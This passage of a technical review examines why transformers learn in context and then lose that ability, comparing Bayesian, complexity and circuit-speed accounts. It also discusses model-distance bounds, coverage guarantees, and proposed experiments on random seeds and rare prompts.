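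If the losses are exactly equal, the term for the difference in loss disappears, and the preference for the simpler solution keeps growing with the number of samples. After a million samples, even a difference of 1 in the coefficient gives odds of about a million to one in favour of the simpler solution. Of these accounts, this one gives the most direct answer for solutions with equal loss. It would favour in-context learning if the networks that learn from their prompts have the lower coefficient.

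Carroll and colleagues used the formula to explain how regression transformers change with the size of the task pool. With few tasks, the memorizing rule should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should lead straight to it. With more tasks, the memorizing rule becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so training should reach ridge regression first and switch to the memorizing rule later. With very many tasks, training should end before the switch.

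They estimated the coefficient by randomly moving a trained network's weights around their final values and measuring the average rise in loss. As predicted, the coefficient of the memorizing networks increased with the number of tasks in the pool, and it exceeded that of ridge at about the pool size where networks began to behave like ridge temporarily during training. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because those networks implement the memorizing rule incompletely. The method also requires a trained network, so the researchers could not check that a memorizing network would be more complex for large pools, where training never produced one.

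Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Carroll and colleagues say the principle connecting the two is still unknown. Hoogland and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of a connection. They tracked the coefficient while training a language model with about three million weights on ordinary text, and its plateaus divided training into stages. The model first learned which tokens follow which, then common longer phrases, and finally the induction heads that copy from context. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages. This is one of the few tests of these ideas on real text, but it did not compare finished models with equal loss.

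### Circuits that share parts

In-context learning can also appear early because its circuit is quick to learn. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* examines this in small transformers that label handwritten characters. Each prompt contains two labeled images and a third to label. As in the earlier experiments, in-context learning appeared and then faded.

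The strategy that replaced it used both memory and the prompt. The network looked for the memorized label among the two labels in the prompt and copied it, whichever image it was next to. If the correct label was missing from the prompt, accuracy barely exceeded chance. The researchers also swapped the two labels, a test similar to the reversed film reviews. Early in training, the network mostly followed the swapped labels, but by the end it gave the memorized one.

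Both strategies used the same second layer, which finds the right label in the prompt and copies it to the output, but they differed in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first layer attached information about each image to the label after it. Later, its attention heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Earlier checkpoints of the network behaved much as before when given the final second layer. Freezing the first layer stopped the change of strategy.

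Sharing a layer with the later strategy helped in-context learning emerge. A network trained on data with newly assigned labels in every prompt could not use memorized labels, so it could succeed only by learning in context. It still got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the second layer from the finished network. Second layers from a network trained only for the later strategy also worked if they were taken from the middle of its training. If the later strategy had already formed completely, in-context learning did not appear.

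The researchers condense these findings into a small mathematical model whose loss has the form

(A + μ) · B + C.

A is the error of in-context learning, and B is the error of the later strategy. The two strategies share some parameters, and C is a penalty for using both at once. If μ is positive, only the later strategy can bring the loss to zero. If μ is zero, either strategy can, so the model has two solutions with exactly the same minimum loss. In simulations with μ = 0, training settled on in-context learning because it was faster to learn.

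This led the researchers to put an exact copy of the image to be labeled in the prompt. The change removed the later strategy's small advantage in loss and made in-context learning persist in both the small network and a 12-layer one. Speed of learning can therefore decide between strategies when neither has an advantage in loss.

### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues also explain the choice of rule by speed, using transformers trained on Markov chains. Bigram inference uses an induction head, while bigram retrieval uses a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head. This head encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes into a "task vector" that identifies the chain, and looks up that chain's transition probabilities. When they moved a task vector from one sequence to another, the network predicted with the probabilities of the chain the vector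 came from.

The time an induction head takes to form hardly depends on the number of training chains, but memorizing takes longer as chains are added. Above about 94 chains, the induction head forms first. A small lead can determine which circuit training settles on, because the more accurate circuit comes to contribute more to the output and therefore receives more of the gradient. If one circuit contributes 90% of the output and the other 10%, the first receives roughly nine times as much of the gradient, other things being equal. The leading circuit can then suppress the other, even if the other would eventually predict better.

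Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by telling the network which chain each sequence came from raised it about tenfold. The first intervention is especially informative because it changed neither the training loss of any rule nor what the network could compute. A trade-off between loss and complexity would not predict the change in threshold unless it also accounted for learning speed.

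The researchers also traced what starts the induction head forming. In a randomly chosen Markov chain, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the one that came just before the current state. This regularity pushes the first layer to attend to the previous state, which an induction head needs for another purpose. When they replaced the second-to-last state in each sequence to remove the regularity, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first. The bias towards in-context learning in this case therefore comes partly from an accidental regularity in the data, not only from the simplicity of the final rule.

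### Where the accounts disagree

All five accounts explain why a network might generalize before it memorizes, and why more tasks can prolong the generalizing phase. They differ on the cause and on what would happen if training on a fixed set of tasks continued indefinitely.

| Account | Why generalization comes first | What unlimited training would produce |
|---|---|---|
| *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* | The rule has a shorter description | Memorization, after a time that can approach infinity as the two rules become alike |
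| Turnbull and Simon | The rule is a polynomial of lower degree | Memorization |
| Carroll and colleagues | The rule leaves more room in the space of weights | Memorization in theory, but not seen with large pools |
| *Strategy Coopetition* | The circuit is fast to learn and shares parts with its successor | Whichever strategy has the lower loss, or the faster one if neither has an advantage |
| Gibson and colleagues | The circuit forms before memorization | Memorization below about 7,000 chains, generalization above |

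Gibson and colleagues attribute their upper limit on the number of chains to how many sets of transition probabilities the last part of the task recognition head can store. They estimated the limit by extrapolating from two measures, getting about 7,000 chains from the time to memorization and about 5,000 from the share of chains that the network memorizes.

The evidence from regression and urns is mixed. Raventós and colleagues found that extra training above their threshold moved transformers towards ridge, a result consistent with a permanent limit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* disputes this, reporting that its transformers moved slowly towards memorization even with many urns. The tasks and networks differed, so both findings could be right. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about why their own models stayed at ridge, but list limited capacity, too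 little training and a loss of the network's ability to change as possible reasons.

The accounts also differ on whether circuits matter. Turnbull and Simon show that generalization can appear and then fade without them, since this also happens in a method with fixed features. But transformers may still use circuits, and the experiments that replaced or slowed parts of them changed which strategy the network settled on. Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. It may describe the order in which a network learns parts of a rule in that setting, while the time needed to assemble a circuit may matter more in tasks that require finding and copying a particular token.

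A network's behaviour doesn't always show which circuit it uses. Gibson and colleagues found that, in a simplified model without an induction head, the task recognition head could also learn bigram inference if it had enough training chains and a large enough task vector. Two networks could therefore make the same predictions on new chains using different circuits.

### Differences between runs

These theories mostly predict the typical course of training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* gives a formula that includes the training time and the number of tasks, but nothing that varies with the random seed. The Bayesian formula gives the probability of each solution for a given amount of data. When one solution is far more probable than the rest, it predicts that nearly all runs will agree. That prediction fits the reproducible behaviour that Goddard and colleagues found outside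 the range of their training tasks, but it doesn't help identify an unusual run.

Gibson and colleagues come closest to explaining why runs differ. Near 94 chains, the two circuits take about the same time to form, so small chance differences can decide which one leads. This would explain why only some of their 64 seeds developed bigram inference, though they did not compare the seeds' losses. Their theory also implies that the difference is temporary. Because 94 is far below 7,000, all the networks should end up memorizing with enough training.

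A simpler network shows how initialization can leave a lasting difference. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* gives an exact solution for a single layer of linear attention. Its training separates into independent directions in the space of weights, each with its own speed. Without weight decay, if there are fewer training prompts than weights, the weights don't change along some of these directions. For tasks with 20 numbers, the model has 420 relevant weights, so 200 training prompts would leave at least 220 such directions. Two runs from different initial weights could therefore fit those prompts equally well and still answer new ones differently. Weight decay shrinks the weights' components along these directions to zero, so both runs reach the same solution.

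The runs differ despite having equal loss on their training prompts, and a large set of fresh prompts would normally reveal the difference. The model also cannot be used to test the competition between the two predictors because, as Turnbull and Simon point out, linear attention cannot express the memorizing rule. When its error on new tasks rises during training, the model is overfitting a limited number of prompts.

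No account has yet predicted which of two language models with equal loss would follow the reversed film reviews. Apart from the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the evidence comes from synthetic tasks in which the researchers could list the likely rules in advance. Reizinger and colleagues suggest a more direct test of whether training favours in-context learning. They would train a transformer adversarially not to learn from its prompt, and count how many adversarial examples this takes. They would then train a second transformer to imitate the first. If the second learned from its prompts anyway, the ability could not have come from the first.

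## What a theory would have to guarantee

The altered model in Reizinger and colleagues' proof has almost no excess loss and still answers every long prompt wrongly. A theorem that guarantees in-context learning has to exclude such models. It could require a stricter kind of closeness to p than a small average divergence, make stronger assumptions about the training data, or cover only the models that training reaches. Alternatively, a theorem could guarantee a weaker property than in-context learning.

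### Stricter distances between models

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* looks for a stricter distance, although its subject is internal representations rather than answers to prompts. It considers models that compute a vector f(x) for each context x and a vector g(y) for each possible next token y, and then set

p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x)·g(y) ).

Most language models end with this step. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation.

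Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that a small KL divergence between two models does not ensure that their representations agree even approximately. The proof gives all token vectors the same length ρ and points each context vector towards the vector of the token it predicts. A second model shuffles the token vectors among the tokens and moves the context vectors to match. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all their probability on the same token in each context, so the divergence between them goes to zero. But tokens that are neighbours in one model are far apart in the other, and no linear transformation can undo that. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never rose above 0.001.

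These models differ in how they rank unlikely tokens, which barely affects the KL divergence. The paper therefore defines a distance based on log probabilities, where a fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.005. Choose a reference token y₀, and let ψ(y; p) be the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) over contexts from the data. The first term of the distance between p and p′ is

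t₁ = the largest standard deviation, over x, of log p(y | x) / ψ(y; p) − log p′(y | x) / ψ(y; p′).

The maximum runs over tokens y, and also includes the same expression with y₀ in place of y in the two log probabilities. The second term, t₂, reverses the roles. It takes standard deviations over tokens and the maximum over a chosen set of contexts. The terms t₃ and t₄ are the largest differences between the two models' scaling factors. The whole distance is

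d = max( t₁, t₂, λt₃, λt₄ ),

where λ is a small constant. If d is at most ε, and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1, where M is their number of dimensions.

This distance partly limits how much two models can differ on rare prompts. Suppose two models agree except at one position in a million, where one swaps the probabilities of two tokens, 0.9 and 0.05. Each of their log probabilities then changes by ln 18, or 2.89 nats. If ψ is 2 nats, t₁ is about 0.0014. For a model with 1,000 dimensions, the theorem is informative only if d is below 0.0005. A distance that small rules out this swap at one position in a million, but not at one in 100 million.

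But trained models are much further apart than that. Two image classifiers that the researchers trained the same way had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, yet the distance between them was about 1.55. One could also add a particular rare prompt to the contexts in t₂, but computing the distance would then require testing both models on that prompt.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. A model's logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before their conversion to probabilities. Write u(y | x) for the logits, shifted to average zero in each context. The squared logit distance is

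d² = E[ Σ ( u(y | x) − u′(y | x) )² ],

where the sum runs over tokens and the average over contexts from the data. A small logit distance does ensure similar representations. Its relation to the KL divergence is

2 · KL ≤ d² ≤ ( 4 (ln τ)² / τ ) · KL,

where the upper bound requires both models to give every token a probability of at least τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.01 nats then guarantees only that d² is below about 234,000, which is useless in practice.

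Swapping the probabilities 0.9 and 0.05 adds 16.7 to the squared logit distance in that context, compared with 2.46 nats to the KL divergence. If the swap occurs at one position in a million, it adds only 0.000017 to the average squared logit distance. The logit distance is more sensitive to unlikely tokens, but it is averaged over contexts just as the KL divergence is, so the ε/m bound applies to it as well.

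### A bound at every prompt

A limit κ on the divergence after every prompt would exclude the altered model:

KL( p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c) ) ≤ κ for every context c, however rare.

If κ is smaller than the least divergence from p that can change the top answer, q must give the same top answer as p. That threshold is 0.463 nats when p gives its top two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. So if p learns a task from its examples and gives one answer a much higher probability than the others, q learns the task too.

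Average loss can't establish such a limit, because the ε/m bound is far too weak for a single prompt. A 100-token prompt with a loss of 3 nats per token has a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰. The excess loss would have to be about that small to guarantee the right answer, and nobody can measure loss that precisely. A text sample used to measure it would almost certainly not contain the prompt either.

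A more realistic requirement is that the model answer well on average over the prompts that users send. If no prompt is more than C times as common among users as in the training distribution, the average divergence on users' prompts is at most C times the average on training text. But if a user sends only reversed reviews, and these make up one in a million training prompts, C is at least a million. Testing the model on users' prompts avoids this factor. If it answers 300 randomly drawn prompts of the relevant kind without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on them is below about 1%. This guarantee covers only the model tested and does not depend on its loss.

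### Assumptions about the tasks

Wies and colleagues' first assumption is that the model's next-token probabilities are within ε of the true ones in every context, including every prompt. They do not derive this from the loss or specify the training algorithm.

Their training distribution is a mixture of tasks, as in the work of Xie and colleagues, but the tasks need not be hidden Markov models. Within each task, the text before a line break must be nearly independent of the text after it, up to a factor c₁. Every token must have a probability above c₂ after any string. Each task must also make up at least a fraction c₃ of the mixture.

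The prompt may still be very improbable. The floor c₂ ensures that p gives it some probability, and so defines a distribution over what follows, but if c₂ is 10⁻⁶, a 100-token prompt could have a probability as low as about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The theorem therefore covers unnatural prompts, but only because its first assumption already requires the model to be accurate on them.

Under these assumptions, a model can come within ε of the lowest possible error rate, and the numbers of training texts and prompt examples it needs grow only polynomially in 1/ε. The proof sets the pretraining error to ε/8. If the right answer's margin over the alternatives is at least ε, then with enough prompt examples the model keeps enough of that margin to choose the right answer despite its pretraining error. If the margin is smaller, a wrong choice raises the error rate by less than ε.

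The tasks must also be far enough apart. The line breaks between examples distort the evidence about the task, so the theorem requires any two tasks to have a KL divergence of more than ln(1/(c₁c₂)) nats, and the lemma behind it requires eight times as much. This excludes a pair of tasks that matters here, in which one gives film reviews their usual labels and the other reverses them, with everything else identical. These tasks differ in one token per example, and that token has a probability of at least c₂ under both, so their divergence is at most ln(1/c₂). That is never more than ln(1/(c₁c₂)), so the condition fails whatever the constants are.

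The lemma also holds if the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped. The model then recognizes a familiar task from the examples and gives that task's usual answer, regardless of the labels in the prompt. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in their setting is more about recognizing a task than learning one, and they leave open what happens with tasks outside the training mixture. A theorem for the reversed reviews would need a way to separate tasks that differ only in their labels.

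### A good response among many

A theory could also promise less than the right top answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study whether a model gives enough probability to good responses for one to turn up in repeated sampling. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score on the task. Their "coverage profile" is

Cov_N = the probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N,

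where the data supply both the prompt x and the full response y. Cov₁₀₀ is thus the share of real responses that the model produces at most a hundredth as often as it should. A low value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed.

A small KL divergence implies good coverage, since

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1),

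but this KL divergence is for a whole response and usually grows with its length. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats. For N = 1,000 the bound is then 1.7, which says nothing about a probability.

The main theorem gives a better bound by going directly from the training data to coverage. It assumes that p belongs to the model family and that training finds the member that best fits n examples. For a family with d parameters, Cov_N is then at most on the order of d/n, up to logarithmic factors. For models with fixed features and a trained linear output, the bound depends only logarithmically on response length. By contrast, the researchers construct a one-parameter model of this kind for which, with probability at least 1/4, the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) for responses of H tokens. Next-token training can therefore achieve good coverage well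 before it achieves a small divergence.

An example shows why coverage is easier to achieve. Suppose an event occurs in one text in a million, and the training data consist of 100,000 texts. The event has a 90% chance of never appearing in the data. If it never appears, the best fit to the data gives it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the coverage profile is one in a million, because that event is the only one the model fails to cover.

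For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover rare prompts. If a model fails completely on a class of prompts with share m, its coverage profile rises by at most m. Even on common prompts, the measure can miss a wrong top answer. If a model swaps the probabilities of two answers, giving the right one 0.05 instead of 0.9, that probability is 18 times too low. A coverage profile with N = 100 doesn't count this as a failure, because 100 samples would almost certainly include the right answer. That is reasonable if a program can check the answers, but less so for someone who wants a single label for a film review. Chen and colleagues also assume that the distribution of prompts is the same in pretraining and in post-training, the later stage that adapts a model to particular tasks. They note that a mismatch would introduce an extra factor to account for the shift.

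Coverage can still be a better basis than loss for choosing between models. In an experiment on finding paths in graphs, the KL divergence fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The researchers propose comparing saved copies of a model in pairs and choosing the copy whose largest shortfall against any other is smallest. In their experiment, this method picked better copies for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest KL divergence. But the comparison uses ordinary data, so it too gives rare prompts little weight.

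### Tests of limited size

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* proves a guarantee about short stretches of generated text. A test takes a prefix and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on real ones, averaged over all positions and over prefixes from the training distribution. Suppose recurrent networks of slightly different sizes are each trained to the lowest loss possible for their size. The main theorem shows that comparing them can identify a network against which no test up to a given size has an advantage above ε. The required network size does not depend on document length.

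The proof turns any successful test into a better model. Suppose a test has advantage α. Multiplying the probability of each continuation on which the test outputs 1 by e^(−α), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. A slightly larger network can make this correction. So if moving to the larger size lowers the minimum loss by less than ε²/(4k), no test of the given size can have an advantage above ε. The proof doesn't require knowing the tests in advance or having a loss close to the entropy of the text.

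But the advantage is also an average over ordinary prefixes. Suppose one position in a million has a reversed label, and a test outputs 1 only when a model gets one of these labels wrong. The test's advantage is below one in a million even if the model always fails. To exclude this failure, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁶. With k = 1, that would require detecting an improvement in loss of 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ nats, and the theorem's bound on network size, which grows as 1/ε⁴, would be about 10²⁴ times larger than with ε near 1. A real network might need far fewer nodes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

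### The missing theorem about training

These theorems either assume that training succeeds or apply to much simpler learners than the transformers used in practice. The result we would want has roughly this form:

A theory would have to guarantee that, for a given training distribution, architecture, optimizer and range of training times, a trained network meets two conditions together with probability at least 1 − δ. Its excess loss is at most ε, and for every task in a stated class, it correctly answers at least a fraction 1 − η of the prompts with n or more examples.

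The probability would be over the initial weights and the training sample. The altered model would be a counterexample only if training reached it with a probability above δ. The class of tasks must include rare ones, since low loss limits errors on common ones. The theorem must also specify a range of training times, because in-context learning can fade. The theorem might fail near a boundary, such as the one at 94 Markov chains in Gibson and colleagues' experiment, where the outcome varied with the random seed.

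Chen and colleagues analyse an optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, but only for models with fixed features and a trained linear output. They find that its coverage can get worse as responses get longer, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length. Other researchers study which algorithm a transformer learns. For example, *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) examines how data diversity affects this.

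*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) predicts from the training data alone when in-context learning should appear and disappear. It uses the urn task from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. Each of N documents has one of D topics, and each topic is a fixed set of probabilities for K different tokens. The document's T tokens are drawn independently from its topic. The specialized predictor, which earlier work calls the memorizing predictor, learns the topics and identifies which one a document comes from. The in-context predictor assigns probability (c + 1)/(t + K) to a token that has appeared c times among the t tokens so far, which also works for new topics.

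An ideal Bayesian learner has an excess loss of about D(K − 1)/(2NT) nats per token while it is learning the topics, so specialization requires many more training tokens than DK. The in-context predictor is simpler, because a table of K² numbers can turn token counts into predictions. Estimating these numbers costs about K²/(2NT) nats per token. If the in-context rule improves on uniform guessing by G nats per token, it becomes worthwhile once

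N > K² / (2TG).

The threshold for the in-context rule does not depend on the number of topics. Specialization begins at around DK/T documents, which is 128 for 32 kinds of token, 512 topics and documents of 128 tokens. Doubling the number of topics doubles the number of documents needed for specialization, so in-context learning lasts longer when there are more topics.

Cagnetta and Christensen trained single-block transformers on many such datasets. Both thresholds scaled as predicted, with no fitted parameters. When there were enough topics, the loss on new topics first fell, then rose as the number of training tokens approached DK. They conclude that in-context learning inevitably fades as the training data grow, unless something limits the model's size or training.

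The theory matches the experiments well, but it is not yet a theorem about training. The formula for specialization describes an ideal learner, and the researchers do not prove that the argument about K² numbers applies to a transformer. They also leave the dynamics of transformer training open. The theory explains the choice between two predictors by their complexity and how much each reduces the loss, so it can't predict which of two solutions with equal loss and equal complexity a network will find.

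### Suppressing in-context learning and trying to restore it

Reizinger and colleagues propose an experiment whose first stage would count the adversarial examples needed to stop a transformer learning from its prompt. An ideal predictor provides a baseline for that count. Suppose that after a certain kind of prompt, natural text gives the right answer 90% of the time and a particular wrong one 5% of the time, while adversarial text always gives the wrong one. An ideal predictor would assign the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one once there were more than 0.85 adversarial prompts for every natural one. If a network needs far more, it may be relying on a general rule learned from other text. It might also be slow to learn from rare examples, so researchers should check how many examples it takes to override an unrelated fact of the same rarity.

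In the second stage, the imitating transformer should learn from ordinary text that the first model generates, because training it directly on the first model's wrong answers would teach it to fail. A control model trained on text from a normal transformer would show how much of the ability imitation normally preserves.

A network can imitate its teacher's outputs well and still lose much of what the teacher represents. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a classifier of bird images. Networks trained to minimize the KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than their teacher did, but a linear probe on their representations identified features such as crest colour barely better than chance (one in 33). When networks were trained to match the teacher's logits instead, one type came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on this test. The result of the proposed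 experiment could therefore also depend on how the second transformer is trained to imitate the first.

Researchers have done parts of this experiment. Reizinger and colleagues' adversarial transformer stopped following the equal-count rule at nearly the same loss, but its prompts had no worked examples, and they did not train a second model to imitate it. The HAPAX method suppressed copying during training, but it raised the loss by about one nat.

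### Many seeds and prompts of graded rarity

Another experiment would be to train many networks that differ only in their random seeds, keep those with nearly the same loss, and test them on prompts ranging from common to extremely rare. Artificial data would be best, because the experimenter could calculate the excess loss and the probability of each kind of prompt. The table shows the largest share of answers a network could get wrong at two levels of excess loss, if the two most likely answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05.

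| Share of positions with this kind of prompt | Most answers wrong, excess loss 0.001 nats | Most answers wrong, excess loss 0.0001 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The loss nearly guarantees that all the networks answer correctly in the first row, but it allows wrong answers in the last. If the networks agreed even on the rarest prompts, that agreement would come from inductive bias rather than from the loss. If their answers diverged as prompts became rarer, non-identifiability would be a practical problem and not only a mathematical possibility.

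The number of seeds matters because the missing theorem is about probabilities. If five runs all learn from their prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and bringing it below 1% takes about 300. Hundreds of runs are practical for small networks on artificial data, but hardly for large language models.

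Existing studies have some of these features. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds, but did not match them by loss or vary how rare the prompts were. Van der Wal and colleagues released repeated language-model runs, which could be a starting point for the experiment on real text if someone first estimated how often each kind of prompt occurs in the training data.
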